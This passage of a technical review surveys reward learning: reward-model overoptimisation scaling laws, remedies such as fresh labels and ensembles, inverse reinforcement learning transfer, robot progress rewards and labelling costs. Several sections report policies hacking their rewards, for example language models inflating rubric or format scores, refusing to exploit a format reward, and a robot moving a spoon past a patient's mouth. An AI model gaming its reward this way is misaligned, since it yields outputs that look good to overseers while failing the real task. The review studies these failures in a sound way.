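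Measuring this effect with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The gold score stood in for true quality, so the researchers could track it while they optimised a proxy.

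They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. To measure how far either had moved from the starting policy, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

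with constants α and β that depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not measured ones.

| Distance d | Samples n | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
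| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at 147 samples. At 24 million, the chosen answers have the highest proxy scores of all but are no better than a single random answer. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at up to 60,000 samples. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy before its gold score peaked than best-of-n did. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores.

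Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the downturn on its own. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 above average is then only 1.5 better on average, but average true quality still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding text after the extra length has stopped helping. In the formulas, noise partly determines α, while unfamiliar answers mostly account for β.

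Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size. Because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, the setup leaves out the errors people make when they prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from Christiano and colleagues' work that learned to appear to grasp a ball.

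### Stopping early and asking again

When the gold score peaks and then falls, the obvious response is to stop training at the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from that policy but not the gold score, and training settled earlier on the same gold-score curve. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

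Either remedy requires some idea of where the peak is, and outside a synthetic experiment nobody has a gold score to consult. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak should depend on the amount of data. In their model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so allowing more KL divergence than the data support brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% increase. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

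Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish fast. The pattern persisted when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. They only selected or reweighted existing answers, and they leave tests with human labels and trained policies to future work.

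Collecting new comparisons during training attacks the cause, because the reward model then sees what the policy has started to do. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With the same illustrative constants and d = 20, one round gives a quality of 5 and four rounds give 12. This result is derived, not measured, and it assumes α and β stay the same in every round. The direct evidence is older and mostly from games, such as the endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when training continued without fresh labels.

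New labels are more useful when they are used mainly to correct rewards that are too high. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a handwritten reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect comparisons between its attempts and those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. When a comparison contradicts the handwritten reward, the correction could either raise the reward for the preferred attempt or lower it for the other. Their method favours lowering, because they argue that most harmful errors are rewards set too high. On a set of tasks built to provoke reward hacking, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a program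 with access to the true reward.

### Newer and larger models

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4-judged win rates. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

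The same curve appears when a reward comes from a rubric, a list of written criteria that a grader applies to each answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2% on a different medical benchmark, after about 240 steps. Over the next 360 steps, its proxy score rose to 72% while the gold score fell. In science, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak. Majority-vote rewards also kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The flaw that a policy exploits can be trivial. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

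In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger policies exploit their rewards less. They trained four sizes of one model family to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The other also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which outputs were reward hacking.

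| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also checks the answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

Reward hacking became rarer as models grew, but most of the improvement under the first reward came before 8 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, 54.9% of outputs under that reward were worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning. With the better reward, outputs improved slightly on average, but 26.4% got worse. In several settings, hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, which suggests that training created new failures.

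These rewards were written rules, so the study is better evidence about the size of the policy than about learned rewards. The judge also came from the same model family as the policies. Other evidence on size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found about the same overoptimisation with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) discusses work on handwritten rewards in which Pan and colleagues found that a larger policy sometimes raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. A more capable policy may be better both at the task and at finding flaws in the reward.

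### Rewards that latch on to the wrong cause

A reward model's errors are easier to pinpoint in simulated robots than in language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks, using a program to label the comparisons according to the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

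| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher return than the successful one, so the failures came from the reward and not the training algorithm.

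The feeding robot shows how this happens. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. With the spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth, and 10 cm past it, minus the distance gives rewards of −10, 0 and −10, while the signed version gives −10, 0 and 10. The two agree on every comparison of approaches from the front, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

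In the reaching task, high joint speeds happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the data. The trained robot folded its arm and spun, reaching speeds far outside the data, where even a tiny weight on speed produced a large reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed improved the policy drastically, but it did not fix feeding, where the misused input was relevant. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger reward model was enough, but adding an input that directly recorded a successful scratch helped a great deal.

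Missing information did similar damage. When the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either.

Tien and colleagues also varied the errors that people were assumed to make when comparing attempts. Reward models trained on labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula were at least as accurate on test comparisons as those trained on error-free labels, but they produced much worse policies. The theoretical advantage of noisy comparisons assumes unlimited data, and 52,000 comparisons or fewer can evidently be too few for it to appear. Measured by EPIC, rewards learned from imperfect labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on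 the states in the training data, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited. A measure of distance between rewards can therefore mislead if it uses the wrong states. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was also a poor guide to the quality of the policy here, although it does predict success in some other robot experiments.

A penalty on departures from the reward model's training data, which should have discouraged the spinning arm, made performance even worse. The proposed explanation is that the penalty came from another trained network, which gave the policy a second thing to exploit. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* proposes getting better information from people instead. People give a reason in words for each choice, and training steers the reward model towards features that fit the reason.

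### New policies on old rewards

A policy that trains alongside its reward model can look fine even when the reward has serious flaws, because the two have adapted to each other. Ibarz and colleagues found such flaws in Atari games when they froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them, and the new policies performed poorly. McKinney and colleagues studied the problem more systematically, using a program to label the comparisons.

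In a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced better original policies, but new policies trained from scratch on the frozen rewards did worse. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model's training data included little of the clumsy movement that a new policy starts with. The model could distinguish good running from very good running, but it was unreliable at rewarding the earlier steps towards good running. This complicates the case for fresh labels, since comparing only the latest attempts can leave the reward model with too few bad examples. The effect did not appear in their small grid tasks.

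One of those grid tasks had two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely went outside it, so the reward model had little data there. A single network often wrongly predicted a very high reward for some outer cell, and some new policies headed for that cell and earned almost no actual reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the data, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

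Averaging works here because accidental errors differ between networks. Suppose that 50 unfamiliar cells have a true reward of 0, that each network's errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and that the inner room is worth 1.5. A single network's highest reward among the 50 cells is about 2.2 on average, which is more than 1.5, so the policy goes outside. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest reward to about 1.0, so the policy stays inside.

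By the same reasoning, an ensemble will fail when all its networks make the same mistake. Every network trained on the feeding data could learn the signed difference, because all the data supported it, and averaging five such networks would not correct the error. Results for language models seem to agree. *PIRA* (2025) describes the robustness of ensembles as partial, and Eisenstein and colleagues, one of its sources, state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

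### Are demonstrations safer than comparisons?

Direct tests of this question are hard to find, so the answer rests mostly on how the methods work. Demonstrations usually cover fewer situations than comparisons do. For example, a good driver's recordings contain no crashes, while comparisons of a learner's early attempts contain many. A reward inferred once from recordings and then optimised is therefore at least as vulnerable as one fitted to comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an error bound for such rewards that also assumes good coverage. The bound multiplies errors in the estimated behaviour by the coverage constants and by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

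Adversarial methods such as GAIL have a protection that comparison-based methods lack, because their discriminator can learn from new attempts without human labels. Everything the policy does is labelled as not coming from the demonstrator. If the walker crosses the railway once in 1,000 trips and the policy does so every time, the best discriminator gives the crossing a D of 0.001, and its reward almost vanishes. The policy is also trained to match behaviour that somebody demonstrated. A comparison-based reward can lead to behaviour better than any in its data, which is much of its appeal, but only by relying on scores that nobody has checked.

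This protection is not complete, since reward rose while accuracy stayed flat in runs by Fanconi and colleagues. It also ends as soon as someone freezes the discriminator. Rewards learned from demonstrations have sometimes still worked after being frozen. Fu and colleagues' state-only rewards worked for new policies in altered simulations, and McKinney and colleagues cite a method by Ni and colleagues whose rewards trained new policies to match the expert. Adversarial imitation therefore looks safer than learning from comparisons for someone who wants only a policy, if matching the demonstrator is good enough. The safest way to check a reward meant for reuse, with either kind of data, is to train a new policy on the frozen reward and have people judge what it does.

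## Generality: carrying a reward to new tasks, settings and robots

Training a new policy on a frozen reward shows whether the reward can be reused on the same task in the same setting. People usually hope it will generalize further, which can mean at least three things. One reward function might still describe the task after the environment or the robot's body changes. One reward model might score many tasks, including some that were not in its training data. Or one method might produce a reward for almost any task, if it is run again for each one.

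| Source of the reward | Same reward in a changed environment | Same reward on a new task | Same method, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of one task | Only under strict conditions | No | Yes, with new demonstrations |
| Comparisons on one task | No guarantee | No | Yes, with new comparisons |
| Scored attempts at many tasks | Partly | Partly | Yes, with more scored attempts |
| Novelty, surprise or confidence | The formula still runs but contains no goal | The formula still runs but contains no goal | Yes, with no human labels |

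### The same goal under different controls

Suppose someone reverses the controls in the five-cell corridor, so that the command "right" moves the system left. A reward of 1 for reaching cell 4 still describes the task, but a reward that stores the advantage of each command no longer does. In the original corridor, "right" had an advantage of 0 and "left" had a negative advantage, so a policy trained on those advantages after the reversal would keep choosing "right" and never leave cell 0.

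The function f that AIRL learns is an advantage of this kind, so Fu and colleagues split off a part, g, that depends only on the state. They call a reward *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics being considered (the rules by which actions lead to new states). They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains optimal behaviour in one suitable environment is disentangled for all dynamics. They also prove that only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all dynamics.

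"Suitable" means that every state is linked to every other, directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The corridor meets this condition only because a step left from cell 0 leaves the system where it is, which links cell 0 to cell 1. In an endless corridor where the system must move at every step, even cells are never linked to odd ones. The learned reward could then be 1 too high on every even cell and 0.9 too low on every odd cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, these errors add the same total to every walk from a given start, so no behaviour could reveal them. But if a later version of the corridor lets the system stand still, staying on an even cell earns an extra 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

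Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. In random tasks with 16 states, they drew new transition probabilities after learning the reward. A reward that depended only on the state still led to optimal behaviour, while one that also depended on the action did little better than random choice. In a small maze, they moved the wall so that the way round it was on the right instead of the left. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the target consistently, because the other learned rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

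The hardest test reused a reward after changing the robot. The reward was learned from a four-legged simulated robot running forwards, whose two front legs were then shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on this state-only reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with −58.8 for a policy that GAIL had trained on the intact robot. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward still produced forward movement but worked much less well than the true one.

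Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the task, setting and robot stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840. This may be because rewards in such tasks often include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

### Guarantees and their limits

Later theory is less encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that none of the standard models of a demonstrator can guarantee transfer to arbitrary dynamics or to an arbitrary discount factor, and that only a change of starting state is safe. Skalse and Abate give a sharper result about dynamics. If the data do not determine how a reward is distributed over next states, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policy under any dynamics that differ from the original ones.

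Even in the corridor, changing the discount factor can make the best policy avoid the goal. Suppose the inferred reward is the success reward plus potential-based shaping that is correct for γ = 0.99, with the same potential as before (0.5 times the cell number, and 0 at the end). The shaping is harmless at γ = 0.99. If someone then trains a policy with γ = 0.9, the bonuses no longer cancel. The direct route to the goal gives a return of 0.96, while walking to cell 3 and shuttling between cells 2 and 3 gives 1.05, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

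The impossibility results do not contradict Fu and colleagues, who assume that the true reward depends only on the current state. That assumption rules out the ambiguity about next states, but researchers cannot confirm it from the demonstrations. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the assumption and restates the condition on connections in terms of the rank of the dynamics, a measure of how much independent information they provide.

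Another way to get a guarantee is to watch people in more than one environment. On the walk to work, lengthening the dry route would supply the second equation needed to determine both weights. Earlier theoretical work covered only whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward, assuming perfect knowledge of both demonstrators' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this yes-or-no test is not enough when the learner has only recorded demonstrations, and replaces it with a measure of how different the environments are.

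The walk example shows why it matters how much the environments differ. Suppose sampling error could shift the difference between the two equations by 0.2. If roadworks add two steps, the estimate of θ_step is off by at most 0.1. If they add only a tenth of a step's distance, it could be off by 2. The paper proves that two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any dynamics, while one demonstrator is enough only for small changes.

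### What a progress reward has to see

All of these results concern a single task. A household robot may have to open drawers, fold towels and stack cups, and inferring a separate reward for each would be slow. Robotics researchers therefore train models that take images and an instruction in words and estimate how far the task has advanced. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey these progress rewards. Apart from writing reward programs, there are four main ways to build one:

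- *Frozen scoring* uses an existing vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) without further training. Some versions measure how closely an image matches the instruction. TOPReward asks the model whether the video completes the task, and its reward is the log-probability of the answer "true".
- *Time order* treats later frames of a successful video as closer to the goal, so frame 6 of 8 gets a label of 0.75.
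- *Comparisons* of states, clips or whole attempts train a model to score the better one higher.
- *Training on progress labels* shows a vision-language model many videos and instructions together with the scores it should give.

Scoring with a frozen model needs no labels, but the scores have no fixed scale and often need adjusting before use as rewards. Labeling frames by their time order takes almost no work, but elapsed time doesn't always match progress. For example, a robot that spends half a video searching for a cup gets a label of 0.5 before it has touched anything. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model can give smoothly rising scores to successful videos even if the scores don't depend on the instruction.

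A single image may not show how much of a task a robot has finished. Suppose a robot has to put three blocks into a closed box, one at a time. When it picks up a block, it may have finished none, one third or two thirds of the task, and the three images can look almost identical. A model that sees only the image can do no better than predict the average, one third. The same problem arises when an earlier success has since been undone. Longer videos help, but a model that needs the whole video can score an attempt only after it ends.

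If the robot's reward at every step is the score itself, it may collect more by hovering at a high score than by finishing the task, as in the corridor problem. Hovering at 0.9 for 50 steps gives a total reward of 45, while finishing may stop the reward. Using the score as a potential, so that the robot is rewarded only for changes in the score, removes the incentive to hover.

### Making failures out of successes

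Most robot recordings show successful attempts, and a model trained only on these could give every video full marks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures in two ways. *Relabelling* pairs a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets 5 out of 5 for that instruction, a partial score for putting the pepper on a shelf, and 1 for cleaning the pot. *Clipping* ends the video before the robot has finished, leaving the instruction unchanged. A language model proposed the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejected examples whose scores did not fit a written rubric.

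The researchers added human-scored attempts from RoboArena, a collection that includes real failures but covers only one type of robot. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on the resulting 45,072 examples. They compared these with 20 existing models on 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, after a person had checked each label. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data.

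The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and the 8-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.892 before this training. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 over the whole test, although it stayed at about 0.80 on RoboArena. The model had learned little about failures on other robots from real failures on one type of robot.

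The average hides wide variation between datasets, as this selection shows.

| Test dataset | Training examples from it | RoboReward 8B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Pick Place | 2,384 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Freiburg Franka Play | 2,856 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Berkeley Bridge | 3,826 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Tokyo PR2 Tabletop | 293 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Austin VIOLA | 167 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
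| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | 161 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.79 |

The RoboReward model did worst on two datasets that supplied fewer than 170 training examples each. On one of them, Austin VIOLA, models with no special training in scoring robots did far better. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results, since the model did well on the Tokyo dataset with only 293 examples. The test mostly measures how well the model handles new instructions on familiar robots and scenes, which is easier than handling a new robot.

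### From accurate scores to trained robots

Lee and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in its training data. The policy had already learned from demonstrations, and this training improved it further. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
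|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% is two attempts, so the gap to human rewards is uncertain. The improvement over the starting policy is much too large to be chance, but the arm was of a type well represented in the reward model's training data. Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, made mistakes a person would catch at once. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers prompted it to describe the failed attempt, its output described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

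In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. This seems at odds with the feeding and scratching robots, whose learned rewards were more than 92% accurate on new comparisons but still produced poor policies. Two differences may explain this. Lee and colleagues included untrained and half-trained reward models, and a correlation is easier to find over such a wide range of accuracy. They also started from policies that already imitated demonstrations, which probably kept the robot closer to the kind of attempts the reward model had seen.

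RoboReward measures progress but gives only one score, at the end of each attempt, so its reward is sparse in time, like the single score for a language model's answer. That score is still more informative than a label of success or failure. In three simulated tasks, rewards learned from five-level scores worked nearly as well as the true success signal, while rewards learned from success or failure alone did significantly worse.

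### Scores during the attempt

A dense version needs a progress label for every frame, which is hard to assign when an attempt fails, for example when a robot picks up a marker, drops it and wanders off. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using comparisons. Its model learns frame-by-frame progress from the time order of successful videos. From real failures, it learns only that the successful attempt was better, so these failures need no progress labels. The training data also includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, which are labelled as 0 progress, and videos that run forwards and then backwards, with progress labels that rise and then fall.

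The model, Robometer, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. Liang and colleagues tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions. These covered six bodies, counting human hands as one, three of which were not in the training data.

An ablation on these recordings shows what the comparisons add. The middle column measures how steadily the score rises during successful videos, and the last column measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

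| Training | Rise during successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Plus comparisons without real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plus real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure barely changes while the second doubles, so a score that rises during successful videos is weak evidence that the model can recognise failure. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on ranking. Liang and colleagues' own model reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both the method and the larger dataset seem to have helped.

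On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised success on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. The 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model reached 55%, partly because it often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. For a robot absent from Robometer's training data, the researchers trained policies on a fixed set of good and bad recordings. With Robometer's rewards, average success across two tasks was 2.4 times that of the best alternative. This is better evidence than the first two results that Robometer generalizes to new robots, though it covers only one robot and two tasks.

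In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models on samples from 24 datasets. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one predicts whether the task is complete, and one predicts which of two images is closer to the goal. All the labels come from time order. The progress model takes as input the current image, sometimes with the first one, so it cannot count repeated actions.

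In simulated tasks that were new to the models, progress rewards raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, about two thirds of the gain from the simulator's own reward, which reached 60.7%. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy tested five times, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, so another training run could easily change the ranking. Adding the three rewards together gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

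Wu and colleagues also tried the other two systems in this setup. The policy reached 57.4% with Robometer and 53.4% with RoboReward, the latter slightly below where it started. RoboReward was at a disadvantage because it was designed to score whole attempts, and here it had to give a new reward every 10 steps. Each of the three teams found its own model best in its own tests, so perhaps the most useful result is that Wu and colleagues, who built neither Robometer nor RoboReward, also ranked Robometer higher.

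Their clearest gains came from using progress scores to select data. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four real tasks on two types of robot, kept or repeated the attempts with high progress scores, and trained the policy to imitate them. Success rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. When they scored the attempts with the original vision-language model, which had not been trained on progress, success rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, including a drop from 47% to 18% on opening a drawer.

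None of these models can detect forces or how firmly a robot is gripping an object, a limitation Liang and colleagues acknowledge for Robometer. A robot about to drop a glass may therefore appear to be doing well until the glass slips.

### One reward model for every subject

Language models pose a different problem, because the dynamics of writing never change. Each new token is added to the end of the text, whatever the subject. A reward model for single answers therefore avoids the changes in dynamics that cause problems for inferred rewards, although one for an agent that uses websites and other tools does not. The generality of a single-answer reward model depends on whether it can identify good answers in subjects and styles that are rare in its training data.

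A learned reward can sometimes carry over to new subjects. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues, trained on competition mathematics, also helped with examination questions that included science. But physics and chemistry also use step-by-step calculation, so the result is little evidence of whether such a model could score legal advice or a short story.

Benchmarks now test reward models more broadly. According to Lee and colleagues, RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy, bias and the link with results after reinforcement learning. Similar benchmarks for reward models that also take images cover perception, hallucination, reasoning and safety. Lee and colleagues think vision-language models are far worse at rewarding robots than at judging text or images.

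Averaging a reward model's accuracy over subjects would be as misleading for text as averaging over datasets was for robots. GPT-5 ranked third of 22 in the robot test, but its error ranged from 0.21 on one dataset to 1.37 on another. Someone who wants to train a model on medical questions needs to know the reward model's accuracy on medical answers, preferably ones written by the model being trained. Even that measurement would not rule out overoptimisation once the model starts writing new kinds of answers.

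### Formulas that run anywhere

IRL and comparison-based training are general in a weaker sense. The same algorithm can learn a reward for driving or for backflips, but each new task needs new demonstrations or judgements. Intrinsic rewards need neither, and "Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" used prediction error as the reward in all 54 of its environments.

This breadth comes from leaving the task out of the reward. RoboReward is trained to give the earlier video of the robot and the pepper a 5 when the instruction is to put the pepper in the pot, and a 1 when the instruction is to clean the pot. A novelty bonus would be the same in both cases, because its formula does not include the instruction. In a game, the designer can place new sights along the path to success. Nobody does this in a kitchen, where a robot could find plenty of new states by breaking plates.

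Confidence rewards vary with the question because a language model's confidence does. But they contain no independent standard of a good answer, and in the tests by Rahman and colleagues they worked for only some models and subjects.

A general reward formula is more useful for exploration than for setting the goal, and PEBBLE used people's comparisons to set the goal. A multi-task reward model could replace those comparisons for the instructions and robots it scores reliably, and people could check the rest.

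## Scalability: human labour, compute and labels from AI

A reward model that covers many tasks spreads the labelling work across them, but somebody still has to supply the labels. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, separately counts human supervision, calls to a large model, the search for a good reward and the training of the final policy. A method can easily reduce one of these by increasing another.

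### What each approach consumes

Inverse reinforcement learning needs people who can do the task and, in its classic form, many rounds of policy training. Comparisons take less skill and less time per label, but they require a reward model that scores every attempt. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that learned verifiers add inference compute, while sparse outcome rewards take little compute but give a weak signal. Intrinsic rewards need no labels but can take a huge number of attempts. Random network distillation took almost two billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

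In published estimates, AI preference labels cost far less than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from a language model, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair of answers, while GPT-3.5 labelled a prompt with nine answers, which form 36 pairs, for ¥0.32. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives prices as of 2026 of $1 or more for a human preference and under $0.01 for an AI one.

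The table compares the approaches for training a language model on 10,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. It assumes that labour costs $30 an hour, that an expert takes 10 minutes to write an answer, and that a person takes 2 minutes to compare two answers. In every approach, the model then generates eight 1,000-token answers per prompt. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, generating these answers and training on them costs $400 per pass over the prompts.

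| Source of the reward | Human hours | Cost of labels | Total for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 1,667 | $50,000 | $50,400 |
| Human comparisons | 333 | $10,000 | $10,400 |
| AI comparisons at $0.01 | Only for instructions and checks | $100 | $500 |
| The model's own confidence | 0 | $0 | $400 |

The estimate leaves out training and running a reward model or discriminator. Different assumptions could change the figures in the first two rows several-fold, but the last two rows are more robust. Using a confidence reward instead of AI labels saves about $100, which is very little in exchange for giving up any outside judgment.

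Labour matters less for simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per task. At four seconds each, these take about 47 minutes and cost $23 at the same wage, so computation may well cost more than the labels.

### Cheaper inverse reinforcement learning

Classic IRL trains a policy on the current reward, compares the policy with the demonstrator, changes the reward and trains again. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that in the worst case the number of interactions grows like |A|^T, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of steps. With two actions and 40 steps, that is about a trillion. The worst case is like a combination lock, where a partly correct sequence earns nothing.

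The demonstrations can remove most of this search, because they show which states lead to success. One of Swamy and colleagues' methods works backwards. It places the learner in states that the expert reached just before the end and trains only the last action. It then fixes the rule for choosing that action, moves one step earlier and repeats. The number of interactions grows as a power of T instead of exponentially. But an early mistake can take the policy to states it wasn't trained on, and the resulting loss can grow with T². Swamy and colleagues therefore also mix these starts with ordinary ones.

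A simulator can reset a robot to any state, but a real car cannot restart from the middle of a junction. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids such resets by having the inner search look only for a policy that can compete with the expert, rather than the best possible policy. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses algorithms that keep the learner close to the expert's data.

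Another option is to update the reward before the policy has finished training. Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, do this by replacing the two nested loops with one. They argue that faster methods such as IQ-Learn learn a less accurate reward, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse it.

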